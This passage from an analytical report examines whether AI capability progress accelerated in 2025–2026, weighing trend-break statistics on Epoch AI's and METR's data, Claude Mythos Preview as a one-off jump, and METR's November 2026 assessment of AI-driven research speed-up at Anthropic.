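Their assumptions explain most of the difference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 0.84 units apart on their scale and 20 points apart on the ECI, so one unit is about 24 points. Their example assumes noise of 0.05 units, or 1.2 points, and 600 models over ten years, or 15 every three months. With those values, the formula gives a standard error after three months of 4.3 points a year, instead of the 14 it gives with four releases and 2 points of noise. Doubling their baseline of 0.55 units a year would add about 13 points a year, which is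 three standard errors with their values but only about one with the others.

Their artificial models also all follow the same trend, apart from noise, so many of them are close to the frontier. In Epoch AI's real data, only 17 of 149 models set a record in four years, about one every three months. When Ho and colleagues raised the noise in the simulation eightfold, detection took 4.1 times as long on average, close to the factor of 4 that the formula predicts. By the same formula, detecting a 4x acceleration should take about half as long as detecting a 2x one, but in the simulation it took only slightly less time, which surprised them.

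Their method also produces many false alarms. It reports an acceleration whenever the later slope exceeds the earlier one by a set multiple, with no test of how often noise alone would produce that result. When Ho and colleagues simulated steady progress, the method reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the data. Even if the method never missed a real doubling of the slope, and one began in one window out of five, only 40% of its alarms would be right. Ho and colleagues recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate, which seems sensible.

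On the real scores, the same procedure put the break in April 2024, when the rate rose 1.95x, from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. An alarm set at 2x would therefore not have gone off during the clearest speed-up on record. The 1.95x estimate is close to Epoch AI's 1.85x, but it isn't independent confirmation, because both analyses use much the same benchmark results.

### Is the speed-up confined to mathematics and code?

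Of the four measures in Epoch AI's report, only WeirdML showed no sign of acceleration; a single straight line fitted its scores best. The other three focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. Epoch AI points out that easily checked answers suit reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding correct results, so progress on other work may have sped up less, or not at all.

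WeirdML, the exception, is itself a coding test, so a simple split between coding and everything else doesn't explain the result. Epoch AI suggests that the test's conditions matter. A model gets five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and companies haven't recently been training their models that way. If that explains the exception, the speed-up is narrower than coding as a whole and depends on how closely a test resembles the training.

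WeirdML may also have too little data to show a break, because it covers only about a year of models from before the reasoning era. If its scores scatter by 4 points, twice as much as assumed above, seven records in that year would give the early rate a standard error of about 5 points a year. That much scatter wouldn't be surprising for an index based on a single benchmark, and it would make a rise from 8 to 15 points a year hard to distinguish from no rise. So WeirdML is weak evidence against a general speed-up, but it is the only one of the four measures on which companies had not concentrated their training.

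Ho and colleagues offer a partial reply. They compared benchmarks from 2024 onwards for which a leading company had published its own results with those for which none had. If companies were mainly training for the tests they advertise, their models should do much better on the first group. The difference was 0.12 units, or between two and three months of progress, and was not statistically significant. But the test compares levels of performance, not rates of improvement, and with about ten benchmarks in each group it could easily miss a moderate effect. The result makes it unlikely that deliberate training for famous benchmarks explains the whole speed-up. It doesn't answer the objection about tasks that no computer can mark, because hardly any of the benchmarks contain them.

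### What changed the trend?

Reasoning models are the usual explanation for the speed-up, but the best breakpoint on the ECI comes five months before the first of them. Part of the gap may come from the method, which fits a line that can change slope but can't jump. Reasoning models began with a jump. In Epoch AI's later table, o1-mini had 136.6 points in September 2024, while the best non-reasoning model released that month had 132.7. The line has to steepen sooner to reach the new level, which moves the breakpoint to an earlier date.

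In the same table, though, progress seems to have sped up before September. Epoch AI's trend of 6 points a year for non-reasoning models averages two very different years. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, the best non-reasoning score rose by 0.3 points. In the following year, up to GPT-4.5, it rose by 11. A straight line through all the non-reasoning models hides this change, so it may overstate how much of the speed-up came from reasoning.

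METR's time horizons show a similar pattern. GPT-4 Turbo reached about 9 minutes in November 2023. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not a reasoning model, reached 19 minutes in June 2024, and its October update reached 30, ahead of o1-preview's 22. The error bars of the last three overlap, so their order is uncertain, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet was clearly not on a slower trend.

Analysts of METR's data disagree about the date and size of the change. Epoch AI found a 40% faster trend from October 2024, shortly after the first reasoning models. Korenblit, in a reply to *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, put the bend in early 2024 and found a slope more than seven times as steep after it. Ho and colleagues report that METR's original study noted a possible change during 2024 from a doubling time of seven months to one of four, or 1.75x. A range from 1.4x to more than 7x is unsurprising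 when the earlier slope is estimated from so few AI models. Korenblit's bent line also had only a small advantage over a straight one. It received 64% of the weight in a procedure that combines statistical models to get the best predictions, which Korenblit calls "a lean, not a clear win".

Epoch AI's April report allows for more than one cause of the speed-up. Over the same few months, companies began to use more computing power while a model works on an answer, relied more on reinforcement learning in the later stages of training, and released models that write out their reasoning. Reinforcement learning could have improved models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet before anyone sold a reasoning model, although Anthropic has not published enough about its training to confirm this. A slope test can only rule out causes that come much too early or too late, so it can't separate causes that arrive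 almost together.

### The forecast of a plateau

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani drew the opposite conclusion from METR's data and argued that progress might soon level off. They fitted an S-curve to the time horizons of 15 frontier models, the last of them GPT-5.1-Codex-Max from November 2025. On the fitted curve, the time horizon in minutes grew fastest on 6 June 2025, the inflection point, and more slowly after that.

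The inflection point of such a curve lies at half its ceiling. METR estimated o3's time horizon at 91 minutes in April 2025 and Grok 4's at 110 minutes in July, so the implied ceiling is a little over three hours. Claude Opus 4.5, released five days after the last model in the sample, had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, but its error bars ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours, so its true horizon could still have been below the ceiling. METR then estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours and Claude Mythos Preview's at 16 or more. METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, which raised its estimate for GPT-5 from 2.3 hours to about 3. The same change would raise the ceiling to between four and five hours, which is still far below the estimates for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview.

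The slope also shows that the simple S-curve had failed within weeks of its publication. On a logarithmic scale, an S-curve's slope has fallen to half its initial value by the inflection point and keeps falling. But the horizon doubled about every three months between GPT-5 in August 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026, at least as fast as in the months before GPT-5.

The S-curve had looked convincing because Ge and colleagues measured errors in minutes. It missed by about 5 minutes on average, and METR's exponential missed by 18. But 5 minutes is a 4% error for GPT-5 and more than a hundredfold error for GPT-2, whose horizon was two seconds. A fit in minutes therefore depends almost entirely on the last few models, and any few points in a row lie close to the nearly straight middle of some S-curve. METR avoids this by fitting its line to the logarithm of the horizon. Ge and colleagues acknowledge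 that the two errors are not fairly comparable and that they tested the curve only on the data they had fitted. They say they meant to show how fragile forecasts of exponential growth are, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own.

Their other model is harder to dismiss. It treats an AI model's horizon as a base capability multiplied by a boost from reasoning, and each follows its own S-curve. The base curve has its inflection point in November 2024 and the reasoning curve in June 2026. The combined forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, so earlier data could hardly have contradicted it. If each new technique eventually stops producing gains, a long exponential trend needs a steady supply of new ones, and a curve fitted to past scores can't show whether that supply will continue.

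The ECI frontier showed no plateau by late November 2026. Despite a flat summer, it had risen by about 20 points in a year. Five months is a short time to judge either a slowdown or a speed-up. If the rate fell by half from 15 points a year, eight releases in six months would reveal the change less than half the time.

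## Claude Mythos Preview as a test case: a single jump or a faster trend

In the spring of 2026, before the flat summer, many people believed that AI progress had become several times faster. Their main evidence was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April, 61 days after it released Claude Opus 4.6. Its score was well above the line that earlier Claude models had followed for about two years. At first, observers had only that score to interpret, and one of them wrote down in advance which later results would help settle whether it was a single jump or part of a faster trend.

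### The bend in Anthropic's own line

To measure its own pace of progress, Anthropic took the best-scoring setting of each of its models and kept only those that set a company record on the AECI. It fitted a bent line to these few scores and divided the slope after the bend by the slope before it. Anthropic tried the bend at each of the three models before Mythos Preview rather than searching for the best date. The ratio of the slopes ranged from 1.86x to 4.3x.

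An analysis on the forum LessWrong gave the rates behind two of these results. The pace rises from 15.5 to 28.8 AECI points a year if the bend is placed at Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025), and from 15.7 to 67.4 if it is placed at Opus 4.6 (February 2026).

The old rates are almost the same, so the range from 1.86x to 4.3x comes from spreading the extra points over different lengths of time, not from a margin of error. The system card for Claude Opus 4.7 put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above the earlier trend. Spread over the 61 days since Opus 4.6, those points add 35 points a year to the rate. Over the 134 days since Opus 4.5, they add 16. With an old pace of 15 points a year, one jump of that size would look like a 3.3x acceleration from the later date and a 2.1x acceleration from the earlier one. If the pace had already risen for good in November, both dates should have given roughly the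 same ratio. Most of the extra progress evidently came in the last step, with Mythos Preview.

The LessWrong analysis multiplied two months by 4.28 to get 8.6 months of progress. But its author also read the scores off the chart, at about 153 for Opus 4.6 and 161 for Mythos Preview, and that 8-point gain is only six months of progress at the old rate. The two results probably differ because a fitted line doesn't have to pass through every score. At 67.4 points a year, the line rises 11 points in 61 days, so if it ends at Mythos Preview's score, it starts about 3 points below Opus 4.6's. The 8.6-month figure then counts those 3 points as new progress, although Opus 4.6 had already gained them, so "six months in two" is the safer summary.

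Anthropic checked the ratio by leaving out groups of benchmarks and models. It also refitted the index using only the data available at each earlier release, to see whether every new model looks like a break in the trend when it first appears. The error bars on Mythos Preview's score were still large, because most of the benchmarks were too easy to measure such a strong model precisely. Anthropic worried most about the choice of benchmarks, since another reasonable selection could have made the model look stronger or weaker. It also said it didn't know whether later models would keep up the faster pace.

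Anthropic credited human research for the gains it could identify. It interviewed the people involved to confirm that the weaker AI models available at the time had not helped them significantly. Anthropic called this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it could least support in public, because the details were secret. It also followed up early claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions by itself, and found that the contributions were real but smaller than people first thought. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out a plan that a person had specified.

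### Six months ahead or on trend

Todd also read Anthropic's chart as showing about six months of progress in two, but he doubted that a feedback loop had begun. The result could be a fluke, or Anthropic could have caught up with its rivals. Anthropic could also have done an unusually large training run, which brings future gains forward but requires a rate of scaling that the company can't sustain. Two other explanations imply continued acceleration: models were acquiring general skills for long tasks, or AI had made Anthropic's researchers three times as fast. Todd found these two less plausible than the first three, but he didn't rule out any of the five.

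Mythos Preview's price was about five times that of earlier models. This suggested that it was about five times their size, which supported the idea of a large training run. According to the LessWrong analysis, one guess at its training compute, 10²⁷ operations, roughly matched the industry's long-term trend. A run of that size could still be unusually large for Anthropic.

Claude Opus 4.7, from Anthropic's smaller class of models, came out nine days after the Mythos announcement and scored only 1.0 point above the old AECI line. If all of Anthropic's research had become three times as fast, this model should have benefited too. Anthropic may not have had time to apply its newest methods to Opus 4.7, but the result is more consistent with Mythos's gain coming from its size than from a general speed-up.

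Marcus thought the alarm was misplaced. He argued that a system that succeeds half the time is unreliable, and that METR's tasks cover only software. He also credited much of the recent improvement to tools around the models, such as code interpreters and automatic checks, and warned that few exponential trends last. These points limit what we can conclude from a 16-hour time horizon, but they don't show whether the pace had changed, because older models were also measured at a 50% success rate on a narrow set of tasks.

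His more relevant point was that Mythos Preview was "not actually far off trend" on the ECI, based on a chart by Ramez Naam. As a reader of Todd's post pointed out, Epoch AI had not scored the model, so Naam converted Anthropic's scores to Epoch AI's scale. The claims of "six months in two" and "on trend" therefore rest on the same scores.

Most of the disagreement comes from which companies the baseline covers. Todd cites a converted score of about 161 for Mythos Preview. In Epoch AI's data of September 2026, the trend line for all companies was at 159.5 on the day the model was announced, so the model was 1.5 points, or less than six weeks of progress, ahead of the industry trend. Anthropic's earlier models had been below that line, Opus 4.5 by 4.3 points and Opus 4.6 by 2.2. Mythos Preview scored 6 points higher than Opus 4.6, while two months of progress on trend would have added 2.3.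 Of the 3.7 extra points, 2.2 closed Anthropic's gap with the industry trend and 1.5 put it ahead.

The choice of benchmarks also affects how far ahead of trend a model appears. Todd's best guess was that Anthropic's index contains more coding and other long tasks, while progress at the top of Epoch AI's index depends more on mathematics. Suppose a model is 8 points ahead of trend in coding and on trend in mathematics. An index that gives coding three-quarters of the weight would put the model about 6 points ahead, while one that gives coding a quarter would put it about 2 points ahead.

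Mythos Preview was particularly strong in cybersecurity. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into a separate index, which showed that the model was a major advance in writing exploits, the programs that turn a weakness in software into an attack. *How good is Mythos?*, an analysis from May, found evidence consistent both with a model exactly on trend and with one several months ahead. It also describes a simulated network attack, set by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps in at least one of ten attempts. That result is impressive, but it is weak evidence about the pace of progress, because steady progress would eventually produce a first success too.

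Finally, Anthropic seems to have scaled its index incorrectly. Todd was told that Anthropic gave 130 points to the October 2024 update of Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of the original version. The update has 134.3 points on Epoch AI's scale. If Anthropic kept GPT-5 at 150, its scale stretches 15.7 of Epoch AI's points into 20, so every score above GPT-5's is too high. A score of 161 on the stretched scale would be only 158.6 on Epoch AI's, which would put Mythos Preview a point below the industry's trend. This is an upper limit on the correction, since Naam's conversion may already have removed part of the error.

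The mistake affects only comparisons with other companies, and the ratio of the slopes stays between 1.86x and 4.3x.

### Grading Todd's five indicators

Todd named five things to watch over the following three months: Mythos Preview's 80% time horizon, whether the next one or two big releases would be above trend on the ECI, whether Anthropic's revenue would stay on its faster path, whether better estimates of uplift would appear, and whether the price of compute would keep rising. This was good practice because he chose the indicators before seeing the results and most of the data would come from other people. But he gave a figure for only one indicator and didn't give any probabilities.

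Todd expected an 80% time horizon of about 6 hours if METR's results followed Anthropic's index as they had before. According to Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon* (2026), METR's estimate was 3 hours 6 minutes, almost a full doubling short. Naam's figure of four hours would also fall short of Todd's.

But reaching 6 hours would take more than six months of progress. Todd put Opus 4.6's 80% horizon at about one hour. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a review recorded on 3 July, Wiblin says the 50% horizon has doubled every four months since mid-2024, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that the 80% trend is very similar. At that pace, one hour would become 2.8 hours in six months. Mythos Preview's 3.1 hours therefore represents about six and a half months of progress in two months.

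But the starting point is uncertain. Metavert cites a METR report from May that put the best public models' 80% horizon at about an hour and a half, with a range from 50 minutes to 2 hours 40 minutes. Starting from an hour and a half, the gain shrinks to about four months of progress. The indicator still supports a jump, though a smaller one than Todd calculated. One more model couldn't show whether the faster pace would last.

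Blockchain.News reports that superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, had predicted an 80% horizon of three to four hours only by the end of 2026. If the horizon had doubled every four months from one hour in February, it would have reached three hours in August. The forecast therefore assumed a slowdown, so the fact that Claude Mythos Preview beat it by several months doesn't by itself show that progress accelerated.

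**The next releases.** The table compares four later models with Epoch AI's trend.

| Model | Release date (2026) | ECI | Trend on that date | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April | 161.7 | 160.1 | +1.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | 162.5 | 162.0 | +0.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July | 161.1 | 163.1 | −2.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 161.6 | 163.7 | −2.1 |

The answer to Todd's question is yes, judging by the next two records, but both margins are small compared with Epoch AI's 90% range for a new record, which runs from about 3 points below the line to 5 above it. Epoch AI also used those two models to fit the line, which pulls the line towards them.

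The question could have been more precise, because a one-off jump would also leave the next models above the old trend. Only a growing lead over that trend would point to acceleration. The lead shrank, and by late July the best new releases were behind the trend. GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 didn't set records, so they may understate what the companies could do, but the public scores showed no sign of a lasting acceleration.

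Todd wanted to know whether Anthropic's revenue would keep growing faster than OpenAI's, or whether its growth would slow once it caught up. Anthropic's rising share of revenue speeds up total growth even if neither company's growth rate changes. For example, if one company always grows 3.5x a year and the other always grows 10x, their combined growth rate rises each year as the faster-growing company makes up more of the total.

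| Year | Slower company ($bn) | Faster company ($bn) | Total ($bn) | Growth of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 | 11 | |
| 1 | 35 | 10 | 45 | 4.1x |
| 2 | 123 | 100 | 223 | 4.9x |
| 3 | 429 | 1,000 | 1,429 | 6.4x |

If the faster company starts a year with a share s of total revenue, the total grows by a factor of 3.5 + 6.5s that year. As s rises from 9% to 45%, this factor rises from 4.1 to 6.4. The factor can approach 10 but never exceed it.

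The annualised 8x growth that Todd reported for early 2026 was too fast for this effect alone to explain. Anthropic would have had to start with 69% of the revenue, but it had only just caught up with OpenAI, and an equal split would give about 6.8x. Anthropic's own growth had sped up. Todd gives an annualised rate of 81x for the first quarter, which means that its revenue tripled in three months.

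The growth didn't slow in the following months. Wiblin reported that revenue grew at an annualised rate of about 85x over five and a half months, reaching a yearly pace of $47 billion in May. That rate multiplies revenue by 7.7 over the period, compared with 2.9 for Anthropic's longer trend of 10x a year. Discounts don't seem to explain the growth, because Anthropic's gross margin on running its models rose from 38% to over 70% in the year to May.

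This indicator therefore clearly showed an acceleration, but in sales. Anthropic had not released Mythos Preview to the public, so it can't explain most of the growth. Wiblin dates the surge to December 2025, when programmers discovered that Opus 4.5 could do long jobs with little supervision. Opus 4.5 was 4.3 points below trend on Epoch AI's index. Demand can evidently rise sharply when a model becomes dependable enough for a valuable kind of work, even if it is behind the frontier.

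More estimates of uplift appeared, but they disagreed. Anthropic's staff had reported a median uplift of 2x with Opus 4.6, and the average for Mythos Preview was 4x. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research nonprofit, put the true figure at about 1.6x, according to Todd.

Surveys could hardly settle whether Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump or part of a faster trend. METR (2026) ran one in May and warned that people struggle to answer complicated quantitative questions accurately. In the same month, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and judged the company's staff survey weak evidence about overall risk, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions. According to The Indian Express, staff using the newest internal model reported an average of 12x by October.

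Kwa (2026), who works at METR, tried another approach in July, starting from the fact that Anthropic's contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. Because coding is only part of research, research output may have risen less. Under several standard economic models, the increase in code still implies that coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's output. The calculation doesn't rely on people judging their own speed, but it assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

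So the indicator showed higher uplift but didn't become much more reliable. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, still said in November that it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

**The price of compute.** Todd reasoned that better AI should make chips more expensive to rent, because the same chip could then do more valuable work. Rental prices had usually fallen by about 30% a year, but in the four months before he wrote, they rose by 30%. By July the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, cost 50% more to rent than in December, according to Wiblin. If both increases started in December, the rise slowed from about 7% a month to about 5%.

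Wiblin attributes this to AI becoming useful faster than manufacturers could add chips, even though the world's supply of compute was tripling every year. The indicator therefore overlaps heavily with revenue. Customers who buy more from Anthropic also push up the price of the chips that serve them, so the two results shouldn't count as separate confirmations. Expensive chips may even slow research, because experiments need them too.

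### What was justified in May, and what came later

By the end of May 2026, it was reasonable to say that Mythos Preview was about five months ahead of Anthropic's old trend and close to the industry trend. It was impossible to tell from one score whether the pace had changed permanently. Even if the pace had doubled in February and stayed there, the model would have gained only about 5 AECI points in two months. It gained 8, so a jump or a measurement error would still be needed to explain the rest.

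A single jump was more likely than a faster trend. Anthropic had been behind its competitors, Mythos Preview was an unusually large model, and Opus 4.7 stayed close to the earlier trend. Revenue growth and chip prices were good reasons to expect more investment, but they were consistent with either a single jump or a lasting acceleration.

That view gained support in June, when Anthropic announced Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. Wiblin observed that progress in the two months between the models had returned to the old rate, even though staff were by then using Mythos Preview heavily in their research. He expected a similar jump whenever a company trains a new largest model, with the old trend resuming in between, but warned that two models two months apart weren't enough to settle the question.

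Anthropic's risk report of August then described an unreleased system called Model 2. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by thezvi, notes that Model 2 was only 1.5 AECI points ahead, about a month of progress, and that Anthropic saw no jump like the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. He suspects that the score understates Model 2's abilities, because Anthropic built it for internal use and may not have trained it in every general skill.

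The evidence changed in the autumn, as Anthropic finished more internal models. In September, its system card for Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5x, as thezvi recounts, and in November METR estimated 1.9x for the period since October 2025. That period includes the jump at Mythos Preview, but the jump added only 5.8 points to the 14 or so expected in a normal year. That would raise the average only to 1.4x, so other models must have contributed too.

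The people who expected a single jump in May explained Mythos Preview better, but anyone who inferred that Anthropic's later models would stay on the old trend was wrong within six months. Anyone who stopped checking after Todd's three months would have missed the change, because the evidence for it came from models that Anthropic had not released.

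## Finding out what caused a speed-up: METR's assessment of Anthropic

A trend line through the scores of Anthropic's internal models can show that the company sped up, but a forecast also depends on the cause. Suppose the pace has doubled from 14 index points a year to 28. If the extra points came from a temporary increase in compute that has ended, the next year should add about 14 points. If AI tools doubled the pace and keep it there, the next year should add 28. If each new model also speeds up research further, so that the pace rises by 10% every quarter, it should add about 32. Forecasters who agree on every score so far could therefore differ by about 18 points in their forecasts for the next year, which is more than a year's progress at the old pace.

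METR looked for the cause inside the company and published its assessment on 5 November 2026.

### What METR saw and measured

From 12 August to 29 October, METR worked with data that Anthropic normally keeps private. According to thezvi, the data included benchmark scores for unreleased models, measures of algorithmic efficiency, training compute by area, headcount, code output, spending on AI agents and internal surveys. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff. The two sides had agreed on the scope of the interviews beforehand, excluding particularly sensitive topics. In a few cases, Anthropic considered information too sensitive to share with METR.

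Anthropic's models have improved 1.9x as fast since October 2025 as they did before, as measured by the company's own index, the AECI (95% confidence interval 1.5x to 2.8x). NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that the past year brought as much benchmark progress as the two years from October 2023 to October 2025.

That interval reflects the uncertainty within one way of analysing the scores, but the choice of analysis matters at least as much. Lorica reported that METR's estimates range from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how it treats the benchmarks. All are above 1x, though an acceleration of 1.1x would be too small to notice.

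METR's overall judgement also draws on the interviews and the rest of the internal data. Most of the staff on the project think that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3x or 3x. The judgement covers only well-specified tasks, and some of the team disagreed with it.

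When METR includes models from all developers, its estimate drops to 1.4x. Epoch AI's public index gives the same ratio, having risen about 20 points in the past year and 14 the year before. The two results aren't independent, because Anthropic's index includes much of Epoch AI's data. Still, 1.4x is probably a better starting point than 1.9x for forecasting the best public model, because companies other than Anthropic have set most of the recent records.

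The 1.9x is also an average over a year, so the pace could still be rising. If the pace had climbed steadily from 1x in October 2025, it would have had to reach 2.8x by October 2026 to average 1.9x, but if it had jumped early and then stayed level, it would still be 1.9x. METR says it may be underestimating the acceleration, partly because there are signs that some growth rates have recently risen further.

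The result surprised METR's team. Research tends to get harder as the easy ideas run out, and much past progress depended on growing compute, so a clear acceleration would probably require a large increase in some other input. According to thezvi, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x this year. Thezvi himself was surprised that so many people found the result surprising. The team's low expectations make it less likely that it saw what it wanted to see, but the data could still be faulty.

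### How newer models raised the estimate

Anthropic's published estimates rose over the year. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the danger from automated research was low. In May, METR judged that the report didn't adequately support this conclusion. METR criticised the staff survey and objected that the argument overlooked the possibility that research might accelerate substantially before AI could do all of it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also points out that the report relied on internal test suites and monitoring that the public couldn't inspect.

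The next risk report, in August, covered the models that existed on 15 July. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as the main assessment, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR had also read a private version of the risk report and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

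Hindsight may account for part of this gap. Model 2, which finished training in July, scored barely higher than its predecessors. Model 3 finished in August or September and Model 4 in September or October, according to The Indian Express, so Anthropic could not have included them in a report about the July models.

Anthropic's September estimate of the speed-up was at least 1.5x. It rose to about 1.7x in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, and newer unreleased models raised it to METR's 1.9x, as Infobae explains. If the old pace was 14 points a year, the difference between 1.7x and 1.9x is fewer than 3 points over a year, or about ten weeks of progress at the old pace.

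A few scores can change the estimate this much because the last points on a trend line affect its slope the most. The next few models could lower it just as easily. If Anthropic returned to its old pace for six months, the average over the eighteen months would fall from 1.9x to 1.6x.

Including internal models can also exaggerate a speed-up if the models are dated inconsistently. Suppose an analyst dated the old models by their release and the new ones by the end of their training, and that training usually ends two months before release. A year of data would then contain fourteen months of progress, which would look like a 1.17x acceleration. Even if METR had made this mistake, correcting it would still leave an acceleration of about 1.6x.

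### Compute, hiring or AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. The baseline already includes the growth in Anthropic's compute during the earlier period, so compute could explain a faster pace only if it had started growing faster too. METR could check this directly because it saw the company's figures.

A company can also get more from the same compute by using it differently. In early 2026, the post *METR Time Horizons* predicted that the faster pace would end in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable fraction of spending on compute. If a company raises that share from 1% to 30%, its compute for reinforcement learning grows thirtyfold, on top of any growth in total compute. After that, the share can rise by at most another factor of 3.3, so further growth has to come mostly from an increase in total compute.

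A shift of this kind could raise the pace for a year or two even if total compute grew no faster. METR's public statement doesn't rule it out, and outsiders can't check how large the shift was. Xataka's *Anthropic pidió frenar el desarrollo de la IA* reports that Anthropic redacted the breakdown of progress into compute, data and algorithms.

Hiring is another possible cause, and Xataka notes that METR's team had no consensus about how much it contributed. Anthropic's revenue has grown very quickly, and the company can spend some of it on more researchers, who would speed up progress even if none of them used AI.

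METR's researchers nevertheless guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though they stress that this figure is very uncertain. If the total speed-up is 1.9x, the increase is 0.9 times the old rate. AI would account for about 0.72 times the old rate, and other causes for the remaining 0.18.

| Total acceleration | Extra pace from AI | Extra pace from other causes | Pace if only AI's part lasts |
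|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 0.24 | 0.06 | 1.24x |
| 1.9x | 0.72 | 0.18 | 1.72x |
| 3x | 1.60 | 0.40 | 2.60x |

If AI supplied 80% of the extra pace, as guessed, a forecast for next year will fall only slightly when the other causes fade. If AI supplied only 30%, the figure in the middle row would drop to about 1.3x.

Judging by the timing, AI could have played a large role only in the later part of the acceleration. The jump at Claude Mythos Preview in April added 5.8 AECI points, and Anthropic credited human research for the gains it could identify. If the old pace was 14 points a year, a 1.9x acceleration adds 12.6 points over a year. If AI had no part in the Mythos jump, it could have caused at most the other 6.8 points, a little more than half of the year's extra progress.

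This doesn't contradict METR, whose 80% refers to the acceleration as of October 2026. METR thinks that other causes probably played a large role in late 2025 and that AI's contribution has grown since. So the 80% doesn't apply to the whole 1.9x, which is an average over a year in which the causes changed.

Any estimate of the percentage of the speed-up caused by AI is uncertain because it depends on how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI. If progress would otherwise have slowed to 0.8x because research was getting harder, AI caused more than the whole speed-up. If it would have risen to 1.4x because of hiring and better training methods, AI caused just over half. An experiment could narrow this down, for instance by taking AI tools away from randomly chosen research teams for several months, but a company competing for the lead is unlikely to agree to it.

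### What outsiders can't check

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to Xataka, the redacted material includes the breakdown of progress, estimates of the speed-up in training, forecasts for future models and the analysis of several bottlenecks. The public can read METR's conclusions in full but must take much of the reasoning on trust, which METR calls less than ideal.

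Access to the evidence Anthropic redacted might not settle the question. METR says that much of it has several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's are unsure how to combine it. Outside experts could have argued for other interpretations if they had seen it.

In a statement printed by ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He said that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and would give others "a roadmap" for going faster. This concern is reasonable, because a public list of the most effective methods could speed up every developer, but it applies less to numbers that reveal no method, such as the share of progress that came from compute.

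METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them, according to KSL. It worked most closely with two Anthropic researchers, who collected data and carried out some of the analysis. METR had good reason to rely on them, since they probably understood the data better than anyone else, but it means the assessment is not a fully independent replication. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and investors may welcome evidence of faster progress, so it would help if somebody without ties to the company repeated the calculation.

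A separate arrangement may make later assessments easier to check. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Their access doesn't cover customer data or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings about risks, incidents or its own practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can dispute in public without revealing what they cover.

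McCandlish also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace "in the coming weeks", including where it stood against its Responsible Scaling Policy. The same month, Anthropic determined that it had met the policy's acceleration threshold. An explanation of how Anthropic separates AI's contribution from that of hiring would be more useful for forecasting than another estimate of the total speed-up, since METR has already estimated that.

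### Why twelve times the productivity isn't twelve times the progress

Anthropic's staff report far larger effects than the index shows. According to The Indian Express, staff who used the most capable internal model in October said, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Yet METR estimates that the models were improving only about twice as fast.

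Uplift is the factor by which AI raises the output of a person or a team, while acceleration concerns how fast the models improve. Besides people's work, research needs chips for experiments and time for training runs to finish. A researcher who can write ten experiments a day instead of one still has to wait if the company has only enough chips to run two. If ten times as many people look for improvements, some will find the same ones.

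Figures from Todd give a rough idea of the conversion. He pairs 1.6x as much effective research labour with progress that is 1.2x as fast. If the relationship has the same form at every size, then

acceleration = (labour multiplier)^0.39,

because 1.6 to the power of 0.39 is 1.2. This is an illustration based on a single pair of guesses, and no one has measured the exponent at Anthropic. The table applies it to the uplift that staff reported, taken at face value.

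| Model in use | Reported uplift | Implied acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2x | 1.3x |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 4x | 1.7x |
| Claude Mythos 5 | about 6x | 2.0x |
| Newest internal model, October 2026 | about 12x | 2.6x |

Each doubling of labour multiplies the pace of progress by 1.3, so even an accurate report of 12x would imply progress only 2.6x as fast. For labour alone to explain a 1.9x acceleration, Anthropic would need about 5.2 times as much effective labour as before.

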